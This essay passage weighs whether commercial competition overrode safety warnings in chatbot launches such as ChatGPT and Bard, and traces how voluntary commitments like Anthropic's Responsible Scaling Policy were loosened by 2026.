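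A chatbot's popularity mostly shows that people wanted one and would forgive its mistakes. It is a poor measure of the harm those mistakes did, because someone who follows a wrong answer about a medicine may never discover that it was wrong, and still counts as a satisfied user.

The other reading is that commercial pressure overrode sound warnings. The best evidence for the pressure is that companies timed decisions to a competitor's plans rather than to new findings about the risk. OpenAI reportedly hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic, in the same month that Galactica's reception gave it a new reason for caution. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. It is harder to establish whether the warnings were sound. Nobody has shown that Bard's advice injured a diver, but such an injury would be difficult to trace, and Google may have corrected the answers before many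 people asked.

The first reading is more convincing about embarrassing remarks, and the second about dangerous advice and emotional attachment. Firms learned within weeks that the public would laugh off a rude or foolish chatbot. They relaxed about the other risks at the same time, although they had learned almost nothing about users who would come to depend on a chatbot, because that harm takes months to appear.

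Competition has since weakened more formal commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped competitors would copy the idea, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in Perrigo's article that such voluntary commitments could easily give way to the profit motive.

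In early 2026 Anthropic revised the policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe, according to Fortune (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as The Next Web reported. That April, the company nevertheless kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic was probably ahead of its competitors at the time, so a delay of a couple of months hurt it less than holding back the first Claude had.
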